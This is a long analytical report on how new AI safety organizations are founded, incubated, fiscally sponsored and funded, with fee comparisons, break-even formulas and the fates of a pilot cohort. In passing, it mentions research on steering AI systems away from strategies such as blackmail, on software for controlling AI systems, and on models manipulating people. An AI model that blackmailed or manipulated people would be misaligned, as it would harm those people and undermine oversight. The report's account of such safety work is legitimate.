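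By 2025 the debate had shifted from jobs to the shortage of founders. Coefficient Giving said it had ideas for projects but received no promising applications for most of them. Kidd blamed incentives, since AI safety researchers tend to have higher status and better pay than people who build organizations. He added that the caution that makes someone worry about AI may also make them reluctant to risk founding an organization. He admitted that he had less evidence than he would like and, as a founder himself, an obvious interest. If he is right, programs should search widely for founders, raise their status and make the first step cheap. Halcyon and Coefficient Giving search for founders, and BlueDot offers a free week as a first step.

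Others think good ideas, or at least people with the judgment to recognize them, are harder to find. Kidd's critic argued that the best AI safety organizations came from people who had written a lot and developed their own understanding of the problem. A company that makes something useless soon loses its customers, but an AI safety nonprofit may have none, so it can continue for years if its funders share its mistake. On this view, an incubator should take few people and have them publish or work under a good mentor before they found anything. Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas thoroughly, but didn't think this had to mean publishing research. He also argued that a field short of ideas should try more of them and expect a few to succeed.

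The critic is right that a nonprofit gets weaker signals when it goes wrong, which is a reason to be wary of programs that move from an idea to a grant in days. But that doesn't tell us who has good judgment about which organizations are worth starting, and two experienced people disagreed about this. When Kidd named seven organizations that Halcyon had helped launch, the critic was excited about two, quite negative about one and neutral or unsure about the rest.

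In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation argued that the field's main shortage was generalists, meaning people who can run programs, recruit, manage and found organizations, rather than money or ideas. They counted over 20 research fellowships, which would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, and about seven programs for non-research roles, which would train around 300. Organizations told them that a research job attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research job often attracted five or fewer, even when hundreds of people applied.

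Kairos and Constellation think that new organizations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field. Operations agencies sell roughly the same services. Program managers are harder to find because they need to understand AI safety well enough to see what is worth doing. If the field already has too few of them, incubators make the shortage worse by starting more organizations that need one. The Generator Residency tries to train program managers, and counts residents who take jobs at existing organizations as successes.

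The numbers come from the organizers' own count and from conversations with about 30 senior people, most of whom presumably had vacancies. They are good evidence that such jobs are hard to fill, but weaker evidence that the right candidates don't exist, since organizations may be asking for too much experience within AI safety. One commenter on *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* pointed out that environmental, labor and religious movements have tens of thousands of experienced organizers, and suggested that the field was looking for people in the wrong places.

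The review found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders. Its author guessed that people start a few dozen organizations a year at most, and that perhaps only a few of them have much impact. The field might already have enough potential founders but too little support for them. Lukeprog thinks the main shortage is of grantmakers, who would find and assess founders.

Over 200 people applied to Catalyze, so interest in founding is not rare. AI Safety Founders filled its sprint within days once it wrote to people individually, which suggests that some good candidates were available but had not been looking. Yet when BlueDot brought seven capable people together, none of them paired up as cofounders. A founder has to know the field, be able to manage people, be free to leave a job and get along with a cofounder who meets the same conditions. Many people may meet two of these conditions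 and few all four, which would explain why an incubator with hundreds of applicants can still report a shortage of founders.

### Founders with a plan and some money

Two founders with $150,000 and a settled plan are past the stage that most of these programs serve. They already have each other and a problem to work on, but they still need a first employee, honest criticism, and a funder who will remember them in six months.

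The Constellation Founders Residency will run from January 11 to July 2, 2027, with three to six teams and up to four people from each. Constellation provides desks in a building it shares with more than 25 AI safety organizations, and assigns each team a staff member who meets the founders regularly and helps with decisions, introductions and hiring. The residency has no curriculum, but teams must spend an average of at least three days a week in the building. Around the fourth month, they review their progress and what they need next. Founders can join without funding, though Constellation expects most to have some. It can introduce those without funding to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more.

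This is a change from Constellation's earlier incubator. Constellation described that program as lasting four months, admitting people throughout the year and welcoming founders who did not yet have an idea. In mid-2026 Constellation still advertised "funding, operational support" in the list of programs on its *Happy Hour RSVP* page. The new residency provides no money, fiscal sponsorship or back-office help. Constellation reasons that people exploring ideas already have plenty of support, and that established organizations have their own reputations and contacts. The teams in between have a plan but lack the staff and relationships to carry it out.

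The free desks would save the two founders $800 a month, or $4,800 over the residency, which adds about nine days to their runway. Moving to Berkeley could easily cost more than that. The introductions matter much more, and they come at a useful time. If the founders' nine months of funding started with the residency, the review would fall at about the time they should apply for their next grant.

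Founders would still need a fiscal sponsor, or their own charity and someone to run its payroll. Constellation lets residents take part in other programs at the same time, including Coefficient Giving's Tailwind. A founder could therefore get a grant from one organization, office space from another and employment through a third, applying to each separately. GovAI comes closer to providing all three, but it hires individuals who are still working out what to build.

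The residency takes at most 24 people, and applications closed on November 15. A team that missed the deadline could ask Catalyze for individual support or, if its project is not technical, wait for Kairos Labs. It could also start with a free visit to FAR Labs, though it would have to arrange its own introductions.

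## What do these services cost, and who pays for them?

Most fiscal sponsors charge a percentage of each grant, typically 5% to 15% according to Northeastern University School of Law, which is $15,000 to $45,000 on a $300,000 grant. Comprehensive sponsors usually charge 10% to 15%, while those that only regrant money charge 4% to 9% because they do less. Incubators generally charge nonprofit founders nothing, so they depend on foundations and other donors.

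### What sponsors charge

Several AI safety sponsors charge less than the usual rate for comprehensive sponsorship. Ashgro typically takes 5% to 10%. SparkWell takes 7%, according to Anti Entropy's *Announcing SparkWell*, and Convergence Analysis takes about 7%, according to its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. Rethink Priorities charges the most of the four, with fees for new projects typically starting at 14%. Educopia, a sponsor outside AI safety, charges new projects 15% for comprehensive sponsorship and 10% for grant-relationship sponsorship.

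| Sponsor | Fee | Charged on | Cost on a $300,000 grant | Smallest project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | typically from 14% | not stated | from $42,000 | not stated |
| Ashgro | typically 5%–10% | revenue | $15,000–$30,000 | not stated |
| SparkWell | 7% | money raised or received during the program | $21,000 | not stated |
| Convergence Analysis | about 7% | spending | about $20,000 | $100,000 a year in spending |
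| Educopia | 15% or 10% | revenue | $45,000 or $30,000 | $150,000 a year in revenue |

The founders in California and Brazil had $62,800 left for computing, travel and a workshop after salaries and a 10% fee. A 14% fee would have left them $50,800, and a 7% fee $71,800.

The fee also depends on whether the sponsor charges on revenue or on spending. If a project leaves with $90,000 unspent, a sponsor that takes 7% of revenue has already collected $6,300 on money it will never administer. A sponsor that charges on spending may have collected nothing on it, unless it counts the exit grant as spending. Founders should ask about this before they sign.

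Rates differ mainly because the work varies by project and by provider. Ashgro sets its fee by a project's size, complexity and number of employees. Each employee needs payroll and benefits, and hiring in a new country means following another set of labor and tax laws. Ashgro spent about $1.16 million of its $2.67 million total on work outside the United States, across seven regions, according to a copy of its 2024 tax return on Siviq, a site that publishes nonprofit filings. Rethink Priorities also runs hiring rounds and supports visa applications, whereas Convergence Analysis leaves recruitment and management to the project.

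Government grants can raise the price further. A US charity that spends $1 million or more of federal money in a year needs a special audit, and a comprehensive sponsor has to count federal spending by all its projects toward that threshold. Some sponsors charge more for federal grants or refuse them. Ashgro reported receiving none in 2024.

The fee may not cover everything. Social Good Fund's *Project Handbook Change Log* gives a project's own legal fees, including those for disputes with employees, as an example of a cost the fee doesn't cover. Northeastern also warns of setup and card-processing charges. If the founders with $300,000 pay a 10% fee and $7,200 a year for the employer of record in Brazil, administration takes 12.4% of their grant.

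A percentage fee is a crude way to price a sponsor's work. A project that spends $500,000 on computing from one supplier gives its sponsor one large invoice to pay, and a 10% fee brings in $50,000. A project with five researchers in five countries could have the same budget and take hundreds of hours to administer. Projects with large, simple budgets therefore subsidize the others and have a good case for a lower rate. A $40,000 project would bring in only $2,800 at 7%, hardly enough to cover the contract and payroll setup, which is probably why some sponsors set a minimum.

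### When is independence cheaper?

Let f be the sponsor's fee and B the project's yearly budget. An independent organization has a fixed yearly cost F, which covers its accounts, annual return, insurance and legal advice. It also has costs that grow with its budget, such as payroll charges for extra staff, and v is their share of the budget. A sponsor costs fB and independence costs F + vB, so the two cost the same when:

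B = F / (f − v)

Above that budget, independence is cheaper. If F is $60,000 and v is 2%, the threshold is $500,000 with a 14% fee and $1.2 million with a 7% fee.

These inputs are assumptions, but Ashgro's tax return shows some actual costs. In 2024 Ashgro spent $34,487 on accounting, $25,512 on legal fees and $2,406 on insurance, about $62,000 in all. That is close to the assumed $60,000, but Ashgro had 18 projects and more than $4 million in revenue, so a charity with two staff should need much less.

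The small charity still has to count its founders' time. If they spend four hours a week on administration, or 200 hours a year, that time is worth $14,000 at about $70 an hour, based on the lowest salary Kairos advertised for its senior roles ($140,000). The cheapest bookkeeping package from WorkStream Nonprofit adds $6,000, and a lawyer, filing fees and insurance add another $6,000, bringing F to $26,000. This somewhat overstates the cost of independence, because sponsored founders also spend time on receipts and approvals.

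A larger organization may want its own operations manager. Kairos's lowest salary for a generalist is $105,000, or about $126,000 with payroll taxes and benefits. Adding bills as large as Ashgro's brings the total, F, to $188,000.

| Fixed yearly cost of independence | Threshold at a 7% fee | At 10% | At 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $26,000, with founders doing much of the work | $520,000 | $325,000 | $217,000 |
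| $60,000, the first assumption | $1.2 million | $750,000 | $500,000 |
| $188,000, with an operations manager | $3.76 million | $2.35 million | $1.57 million |

Comparing sponsors across a row can mislead, because a 14% sponsor usually does more than a 7% one. If the 14% sponsor's hiring and visa work would otherwise take up half of an operations manager's time, leaving would add $63,000 to the founders' costs. That brings F to $89,000 and the threshold to about $742,000, compared with $520,000 for a basic 7% sponsor. A project that uses the extra services could therefore sensibly stay longer with the more expensive sponsor.

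Founders can also reduce F by hiring specialists part-time. *How to accelerate your new EA organization* compares one full-time generalist with four specialists who work 500 hours each. It argues that the specialists would probably be better value and might bill 5% to 15% fewer hours, though the author calls that figure speculative and works for Rethink Priorities' Special Projects team, which sells such services.

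Social Impact Commons, which promotes fiscal sponsorship, argues that a group can have an independent mission without its own legal entity. Its *Possible Futures* reports that 88% of American nonprofits have less than $500,000 in annual revenue. By the $60,000 estimate of administrative costs, nearly nine in ten nonprofits would save money with a sponsor that charges 14%, but many of them are tiny groups whose volunteers do the accounts and which spend far less than that on administration.

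Savings just above the threshold are also small. With a 10% fee and F at $60,000, a project with an annual budget of $800,000 saves only $4,000 a year by leaving. If the move costs $20,000 in legal fees and staff time, the project needs five years to recover that cost, compared with one year if its budget is $1 million.

### Do the fees cover the work?

Ashgro took in $2,104,518 in 2023, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit finances. At its current rates, it would have earned roughly $105,000 to $210,000 in fees on that amount, enough to pay one or two people at the salaries Kairos offers. Cause IQ lists pay of $42,307 for Ashgro's chief operating officer and none for its chief executive.

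Ashgro's donations and grants doubled to about $4.19 million in 2024, which implies fees of $209,000 to $419,000 at its rates of 5% to 10%. Its return lists $351,838 in management costs, so it would need an average fee of about 8.4% to cover them. That is within its range, but probably only because salaries were low. The return shows $44,675 for the full-time chief executive, less than half of what Kairos offers a generalist.

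Ashgro's unrestricted net assets rose from $118,278 to $296,423 during 2024, a reserve large enough to cover about ten months of management costs. Even a 10% fee on every donation would not have raised enough to cover both the management costs and that increase. Some donors may have given to Ashgro itself, or the management costs may include some of the projects' own travel and rent.

Ashgro also has enough cash to cover its restricted funds, which the International Humanities Center did not. At the end of 2024 it held about $3.19 million in cash and savings against $2.91 million in restricted funds. But Grantable's *Ashgro Inc* shows that the IRS received the tax return with these figures only in January 2026, so a founder who checks now sees a balance almost two years old.

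Ashgro charges fees on the revenue its projects receive but does much of the work later, so growth may make its finances look stronger than they are. In 2024, its projects received far more than they spent. If revenue fell to that year's spending, $2.67 million, fees would be $134,000 to $267,000, well below Ashgro's management costs. A sponsor in that position could raise its rates, cut staff or use its reserve.

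Rethink Priorities is harder to assess because its sponsorship program is part of a larger research organization. It expected seven sponsored or incubated projects to spend $6.45 million in 2024, with four full-time staff supporting them (Rethink Priorities, 2024). If every project had paid 14%, fees would have totaled about $900,000. Actual income was probably lower, since 14% is the starting rate for new projects and the team launched some projects itself.

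Employing four people at the rate Kairos pays generalists outside the most expensive cities would cost roughly $500,000 to $700,000 with taxes and benefits. That leaves $200,000 to $400,000 of the roughly $900,000 in fees for legal advice, software, insurance and the team's use of Rethink Priorities' finance department. At 7%, the same projects would have paid about $450,000, less than the four staff would cost. So 14% looks like a realistic price for this much help, and Ashgro's lower rate probably reflects both fewer services and lower pay.

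### Income from clients

Impact Ops is funded by client fees. It started with a loan, which it planned to finish repaying in 2025, and took in over $1 million in its first two years. That is an average of roughly $20,000 from each of its clients, of which there were about 50. Its staff had worked a combined ten years by then, so it took in about $100,000 per year of staff work.

Charging clients fees is probably the most direct test of whether anyone values the service, since clients can stop paying. But an agency that depends on fees can do little for founders who have no money. It also has an incentive to find more work to do, though a client can check for that by asking another agency for a price.

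Sponsors have a financial incentive to keep growing projects because their income grows with them. If a project goes from $300,000 to $2 million a year, a 10% sponsor's fee rises from $30,000 to $200,000, just when leaving starts to make sense for the project. Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, criticized Arabella Advisors, a firm that managed several large sponsors, over this incentive. An Arabella paper had described sponsorship as a productive long-term solution for many projects, and the center pointed out that Arabella gained financially when projects stayed.

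SparkWell limits this problem by setting a date for each project to leave. It can afford to lose them partly because EA Funds gave it a grant to build the program. SparkWell also pays Impact Ops for bookkeeping, so part of each project's fee goes to that agency.

### Income from donors

Incubators can't easily charge people who have just left their jobs, so donors pay. Donors also fund the free support that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) gives university groups. By July 2022, BERI had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

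Catalyze Impact originally planned to spend $635,000 on an incubator for 20 participants, or $31,750 each. The budget included $149,000 for accommodation in London, $146,000 for stipends and $139,000 for eight months of staff salaries. The stipends were only about $2,400 a month, so cutting them much would have excluded people with families or mortgages.

Before the pilot, Catalyze was short of money, like the founders it wanted to help. It had received $30,000 from the funder Lightspeed and was spending about $5,000 a month. Ryan Kidd gave it $15,000 to cover three months because he did not want it to fail while larger donors were deciding. Ashgro's 2024 return lists Catalyze among its projects, so the incubator also used a fiscal sponsor.

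Catalyze Impact's seed network of donors and investors gives money to the new organizations rather than to the incubator. It asks investors to have at least $20,000 a year to invest, slightly more than it asks of donors, and expects each round to take members two to ten hours. Luthien, which is developing tools for controlling AI systems, raised nearly $190,000 from the donors' circle. Coordinal Research, which automates safety research, raised $110,000 from the circle's members. Wiser Human received $15,000, bringing the total for the three organizations to about half of what Catalyze had originally wanted for its whole pilot.

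The network lets founders pitch to several donors instead of one, but it also encourages Catalyze to choose founders whom those donors will like. One of Catalyze's original targets was for at least 30% of its organizations to raise over $1 million each within a year. That is a reasonable measure of progress, but an incubator that pursued it too closely would favor projects that are easy to fund over useful ones that are hard to explain to donors.

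In 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years, more than 350 times the roughly $130,000 that Catalyze had raised by mid-2024. Most of the grant probably won't go to Kairos Labs, its planned incubator, since Kairos has several other programs to run. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and aimed for 18 by the end of the year. Even at $250,000 each, 18 salaries would use only $4.5 million of the grant's roughly $25 million a year.

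Kairos was also among Ashgro's projects in 2024. A 5% fee on $25 million a year would be $1.25 million, more than three times Ashgro's total management costs in 2024. An organization of that size has strong reason to run its own accounts or negotiate a much lower fee.

Donors can pay for things that no founder could afford, such as a long search for a co-founder or advice that ends with someone deciding not to start an organization. But when donors pay, an incubator can keep them happy for years without being much use to founders, who have little reason to complain about a free service.

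### Income from equity

Accelerators that take equity pay for their programs with the stakes they take in the companies they help. For example, an accelerator might invest $125,000 in each of 20 companies for 7% of each, spending $2.5 million before paying any staff. If 19 of the companies fail and the other sells for $100 million, the accelerator's share is worth $7 million, or less if later investors have diluted it.

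An accelerator like this can tolerate many failures, as can a donor who hopes for an occasional great success, but the accelerator needs its one success to make a lot of money. A company that sells a useful safety test to five AI developers may never be worth $100 million, while one that also sells tools for building more capable models might be. *Founder Toolkit* lists investors who want both safety and profit, including Mythos Ventures and the Auspicious Fund. Catalyze tells its investors that the market for technology that makes AI safer to use could reach $276 billion by 2030. If that forecast is roughly right, more safety work could pay for itself.

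Paying with equity takes no cash at the start, so it doesn't shorten the founders' runway. It becomes expensive only if the company succeeds. In the example, the founders have given up a stake worth $7 million in exchange for $125,000 and what they learned from the program.

### One donor at several stages

Coefficient Giving now pays for training, office space and an incubator, and also makes the larger grants that many participants in these programs will later apply for. Kairos thanks Coefficient Giving's staff for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. A founder whose idea doesn't appeal to Coefficient Giving may therefore face the same unfavorable view at several stages.

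Other donors are less separate than they look. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz as the funders of its 2026 round. Moskovitz also co-founded Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main partner. The fund recommended $37,000 and $166,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network, a technical research group. If the two sums follow the order of the donors' names, over 80% came from Moskovitz. However, the fund chooses grants through its own process, so a founder still gets a second opinion even when the money comes from the same person.

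Another source is Manifund, which lets individual experts make small grants. It has given $5.1 million in 331 grants, an average of about $15,000, including $20,000 to Luthien in April 2025. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the £27 million Alignment Project and has announced its first 60 grants. The project's backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. That is a lot of money for research, but it may be of little help to someone starting a training program or a policy group.

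Tax returns make it hard to tell how much a sponsor's projects depend on one donor. Grantable traces about $2.9 million in grants to Ashgro in 2023 and 2024, less than half of what Ashgro received. More than half of the traced money came through Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which manage donor-advised funds, so the returns don't show who chose to give it.

Coefficient Giving argues in its defense that many of these projects would not otherwise exist. lukeprog writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. Grantmakers are scarce, so incubators that find and prepare good founders would let each grantmaker support more of them. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024, has given more since, and started Project Tailwind to encourage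 more ambitious organizations.

Catalyze had to shrink its pilot for lack of money, which supports this defense. A large donor would have let more people take part, even if the donor had influenced who was chosen.

Having the same donor at both stages can make a project more likely to get funded. Suppose an unusual project has a 30% chance of appealing to any given judge. If it needs an incubator and then a funder, and the two judge independently, its chance of passing both is 9%. If they share the same opinions, the chance is 30%. But a founder who can apply directly to three independent funders has about a 66% chance that at least one will say yes. Founders are limited most by having nowhere else to go after a refusal, and a donor could help by giving other people money to grant as they see fit.

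On balance, Coefficient Giving's money has probably widened the range of organizations that people start, because without it there would mostly have been much less support. The case for a second large donor is still strong, because if the foundation misjudges a whole type of project, an incubator that shares its views is unlikely to correct the mistake.

Relying on a single donor also puts many renewals at risk at the same time. Kairos Labs plans to start in early 2027, so a team that leaves that summer with a year of funding will be looking for its next grant in mid-2028. By then, Kairos's own two years of funding will be close to running out, and the team and Kairos may both be applying to Coefficient Giving.

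## What became of the AI safety organizations that used them?

In 2025 Catalyze Impact introduced all eleven organizations from its pilot, with their plans, legal forms and funding goals. It did so before anyone knew which would last, so the list includes those that later failed. Ten gave a funding goal. The median was $400,000 and the total was about $4.5 million, counting the lower figure where an organization gave two.

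| Organization | Field | Legal form at the start | Sum sought | Later funding | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | safeguards for AI agents | probably nonprofit | $400,000 | $15,000 from Catalyze's donors | active, December 2025 |
| Jacques Thibodeau's unnamed start-up | automated safety research | public-benefit corporation | $400,000 | shared Coordinal's $125,000 | merged into Coordinal, which wound down in 2026 |
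| TamperSec | tamper-detecting cases for AI hardware | company | $1.5 million–$2 million | not known | hiring, early 2025 |
| Netholabs | brain emulation | company | not stated | not known | active, March 2026 |
| More Light | protecting whistleblowers at AI companies | nonprofit | about $700,000 | not known | not known |
| Lyra Research | automated safety research | probably nonprofit | $100,000 | $125,000, as Coordinal | became Coordinal, which wound down in 2026 |
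| Luthien | software for controlling AI systems | nonprofit | $500,000 | at least $200,000 | active in 2026, but split in two |
| Live Theory | research methods that adapt to context | nonprofit at first | $100,000–$500,000 | not checked | not checked |
| Anchor Research | tests of AI agents that run for days or weeks | probably nonprofit | $50,000–$200,000 | not checked | not checked |
| Aintelope | safety methods modeled on biology | nonprofit | $475,000 | not checked | not checked |
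| AI Leadership Collective | fellowships for AI company staff | nonprofit | $264,000–$532,000 | seed funding, sum not stated | apparently became a communications project in 2025 |

An organization marked "not checked" may be doing well. Even a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that an organization failed. More Light, for example, helps people who challenge powerful AI companies, so it has good reason to keep quiet about its work.

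Wiser Human kept operating on very little money. Its *Expression of Interest* describes a first project that took methods employers use against disloyal insiders and adapted them to steer AI systems away from strategies such as blackmail. The project ended with a paper in October 2025. Wiser Human spent all the project's money on computing, mainly for 60,000 tests, so none went to the founders.

TamperSec already had support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two other programs when Catalyze introduced it. In early 2025 TamperSec was advertising for two engineers and a business development lead, and hoped to bring a product to market that year. Netholabs records brain activity in freely moving mice to build models of their brains. Larsen, one of its three co-founders, was still working mostly there a year after the pilot.

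The AI Leadership Collective planned to take 25 employees of leading AI companies through a three-month fellowship. Its co-founder Cecilia Callas, whose testimonial appears in Catalyze Impact's *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*, later reported seed funding for a different project, on AI safety communications. The founders have stayed in the field, but the fellowship may never have run.

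### Coordinal runs out of money

Ronak Mehta joined the pilot and founded Lyra Research, which planned to have AI agents do safety research. Mehta's first partnership there ended in late January 2025. Mehta then teamed up with another participant, Jacques Thibodeau, whose start-up had much the same aim. They called the merged organization Coordinal Research.

According to Mehta's 2026 post-mortem, the two founders then spent much of the first half of 2025 writing grant applications, none of which succeeded. In April, a contact at a co-working space reintroduced them to a funder who had turned both of them down when they pitched at Catalyze. Mehta spent about three hours on one email, and the founders raised $125,000 as an investment that could later convert into shares.

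After weeks of uncertainty about whether the organization should be a nonprofit, Mehta gave up on the question and set up a Delaware company in a day. More than half of the money went to computing and contractors. According to Mehta, the rest could not have paid two salaries in the San Francisco Bay Area for more than six months.

In September the founders joined 5050, the start-up program for scientists and engineers. They and the other AI safety teams there found that investors mostly wanted security products. Mehta and Thibodeau stopped working together in October. Mehta found a new co-founder in November, but that partnership ended in late January 2026.

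Mehta made one last attempt alone. On a set of AI research tasks from the testing organization METR, the system's average score almost tripled in a month, which cost about $30,000 in computing. But Mehta showed the product to a friend, who couldn't work out how to use it. Mehta had been talking to Coefficient Giving since December and asked it for $1 million for a year. It declined in April, citing a lack of research experience. The company still exists on paper, but Mehta has stopped work on it.

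Mehta found the legal and administrative work annoying, and unwinding a company that two people owned equally took time. But the main causes were too little money, too many jobs for one person, and large AI companies building the same product faster. An early version of Mehta's system did much the same thing as Claude Code, which Anthropic then released.

A fiscal sponsor might have spared Mehta some of the paperwork. Mehta even wonders whether independent funding and a loose affiliation, with no organization, would have been better. But a charity could not have offered the shares that Coordinal promised its investors, so the founders would have needed a different source of money.

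Mehta also suspects that small grants can do harm, by keeping a founder going without paying for enough work to succeed. EA Funds argues for small grants because they let people try things. The two views are compatible if the grant is for a short test with a clear end. Coordinal needed expensive computing and two salaries, so $125,000 kept it going for a time without settling whether the idea worked. Mehta regrets not running the METR tests six to ten months earlier, when good scores might have impressed a funder.

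### Luthien splits in two

Jai Dhyani's nonprofit, Luthien, had the best start of the three successes that Catalyze highlighted. Within three months of the program's end, Dhyani had enough money to operate for more than a year. Dhyani writes in *Developing AI Control for Immediate Real-World Use* that Luthien's first $200,000 or so came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund ($150,000), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($30,000) and individuals.

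Luthien nearly needed a fiscal sponsor too. It wanted to apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund again while its charity status was pending, but the fund asked applicants for proof of that status. Manifund agreed to act as sponsor for 5% of any grant. The offer helped Luthien apply without waiting for the tax authorities, and it won the grant.

Dhyani's final accounts list $164,279 in spending. Staff costs made up 87% of that, desks and other workspace 7%, and state and regulatory fees just $145. The total excludes anything investors later paid for.

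In early 2026, Dhyani and a co-founder, Scott Wofford, set up an investor-funded company to develop Luthien's software. Meanwhile, the nonprofit almost stopped spending. Around June, Dhyani left the project and Wofford took it over. The software works and is free, but Dhyani had concluded that it met few real needs, partly because AI companies had built similar safeguards into their own products. The nonprofit still exists, and Dhyani planned to lead it under a new name.

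Dhyani has since had no trouble raising money for a new project, Separatrix, which works on cooperation between people and AI systems. Manifund lists about $205,000 in donations to it in 2026, including one of $150,000. Donors seem to have backed the founder as much as the product, so counting surviving organizations would leave out some of what the pilot produced.

In both cases, large AI companies entered the same area within a year, and an incubator could have done little about that except warn the founders. Payroll and accounting did not determine either outcome.

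### How many survived?

Whether at least one person still works mainly on an organization or its direct successor is a more useful test of survival than whether the organization still exists legally. Luthien passes this test because Wofford's company carries on the work, but Coordinal fails it despite still being a registered company.

The count depends almost as much on the date. At the end of 2025, none of the eleven was known to have closed, because Mehta was still running Coordinal with a new partner. Three months later, two of the eleven were no longer separate organizations, because Lyra and Thibodeau's start-up had become part of Coordinal.

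The survival rate should count every organization that entered. At the end of March 2026, two of the 11 entrants, Netholabs and Luthien, were clearly active, and two had closed. The other seven were uncertain, including Wiser Human, whose last record is a few months older. The survival rate was therefore between 18% (2 of 11) and 82% (9 of 11). Excluding the uncertain organizations would give 50%, but that assumes they fared like the rest. Counting the merged organizations as one would overstate survival, because the two closures would be counted as one.

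Even a complete count would leave a wide margin of error. Suppose that eight of the eleven turned out to have survived, which is 73%. A common way to estimate the likely range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (8/11), n is the number of organizations (11), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 43% to 90%. If 80 of 110 organizations had survived, the share would still be 73%, but the interval would be 64% to 80%.

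The formula also assumes that each organization's fate is independent of the others'. These eleven started in the same months and often wanted money from the same funders, and one change in AI products hurt both Coordinal and Luthien. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the formula gives.

### What Catalyze claims

Catalyze had incubated about 15 organizations by March 2026, and most had raised six- or seven-figure sums, according to a copy of its program page at Longterm Wiki. The page doesn't name the organizations that raised these sums.

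Luthien and Coordinal both qualify, although Mehta had stopped working on Coordinal by then. The total money an organization has raised never falls, even if the organization closes. The two founders who spend $16,000 a month could live on $100,000 for only a little over six months.

Catalyze originally aimed for at least 30% of its organizations to raise over $1 million within a year, which was a harder target. We can't tell whether it met that target from a claim that combines six- and seven-figure sums. None of the three organizations that Catalyze highlighted came close to $1 million in the months after the program.

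Catalyze also planned to count partnerships that lasted four months beyond the program as successes. Mehta and Thibodeau would have qualified in June 2025 but parted four months later, so four months is clearly too short a test. After three partnerships that ended, Mehta now thinks the usual advice to find a co-founder partly serves to reassure funders, and would have preferred to go solo from the start, though this is only one founder's view.

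Soon after the pilot ended, participants estimated that it had saved them 11 months, but that estimate only measures speed. Coordinal may well have started months earlier because of Catalyze, yet it closed about a year after the program ended. Catalyze was still using the 11-month figure in its September 2025 hiring post, according to Longterm Wiki's summary.

### Projects under a fiscal sponsor

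Survival is harder to define for sponsored projects, because a project that leaves its sponsor may have shut down or become independent. If Epoch dropped off a sponsor's list because it had become independent, for example, that would be a sign of success.

| Project | Sponsor | Time under sponsor | Exit | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Rethink Priorities | listed in 2023 and 2025 | date not checked | active in 2026 |
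| Epoch | Rethink Priorities | listed in 2023 | date not checked | active in 2026 |
| Existential Risk Alliance | Rethink Priorities | listed in 2023 | date not checked | not checked |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Rethink Priorities | listed in 2025 | planned in late 2025 | not checked |
| Truthful AI | Rethink Priorities | listed in 2025 | date not checked | not checked |
| Timaeus | Ashgro | not checked | date not checked | not checked |
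| Apart Research | Ashgro | not checked | date not checked | eight staff, October 2026 |
| Kairos | Ashgro | listed in 2024 | date not checked | 12 staff in 2026; $50 million from Coefficient Giving |

The fairest group to follow is the seven projects Rethink Priorities named at the end of 2023, because nobody chose them with hindsight. They were Apollo, Epoch, the Existential Risk Alliance, Condor Camp, Consultants for Impact, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and the Insect Institute. Apollo and Consultants for Impact were still receiving support in 2025. Epoch was active in 2026, when its director and Apollo's chief operating officer were helping new projects by advising Catalyze's founders.

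At least three of the seven therefore lasted two years or more. It is unclear whether the other four did, so the two-year survival rate is between 43% and 100%. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the effect of sponsorship, because Rethink Priorities only took projects that had funding or expected it.

Nandini Shiralkar, who led the Existential Risk Alliance, described the benefit more directly. She credited Rethink Priorities with letting her team concentrate on the fellows in its summer research fellowship in Cambridge. That summer the team ran 34 events and met every fellow weekly. A small team doing its own payroll might have managed less. However, Rethink Priorities chose this testimonial, as it did the one from Epoch.

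By late 2025 Rethink Priorities was sponsoring nine projects. It had supported 15 in total by the end of that year, which suggests that about six had already left or closed. One of the nine, a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was about to become independent. Davis, Rethink Priorities' chief executive, said the institute's departure and changing American compliance rules were extra burdens on the sponsor's operations staff. A spin-out can therefore slow a sponsor's other projects as well as the one leaving.

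### Kairos grows while Apart recovers

Kairos and Apart Research both used Ashgro, and both bring large numbers of newcomers into AI safety. Their finances have been very different.

Kairos began in mid-2024 and had only three staff in January 2026, but its programs had grown quickly. Its program for university groups grew from supporting 15 student organizers a semester to more than 100. SPAR, its part-time research program, received 2,400 applications in one round and 6,000 in a round six months later. Kairos had kept the cost of each extra participant low, which let it grow without hiring.

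In February Kairos decided to expand, and later in the year it announced the $50 million from Coefficient Giving. By then it had 12 staff. It had therefore shown that its programs could grow before it received the large grant, and most founders should expect the same order. Timing also helped, and Kairos cites the greater availability of funding as one reason it changed its plan.

Apart Research organizes weekend research competitions and longer fellowships. It survived a funding shortfall in 2025. Its *About* page listed eight staff in October 2026. Four test AI models or study how models might manipulate people, one coordinates the competitions, and another leads the fellowships.

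Apart ran short of money despite a long record of activity, with more than 50 competitions, 8,700 participants and 60 publications. A funder may admire these totals and still ask how many participants went on to do important work.

Kairos tried to answer that question by having an AI agent search for former participants and its staff check the results by hand. Kairos found about 80 people in full-time jobs at established AI safety organizations. It calls this a conservative estimate, and the manual check makes it more credible than a survey. The estimate would be more useful alongside the total number of participants, since SPAR alone expected to accept over 500 people in its latest round.

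A count of surviving organizations would include both Kairos and Apart, but it would miss that one was hiring for ten roles while the other had recently been short of money. Their finances differed even though they shared a sponsor, because Ashgro can keep a project's accounts but can't make a funder like its work.

### Ten million dollars and fifty people

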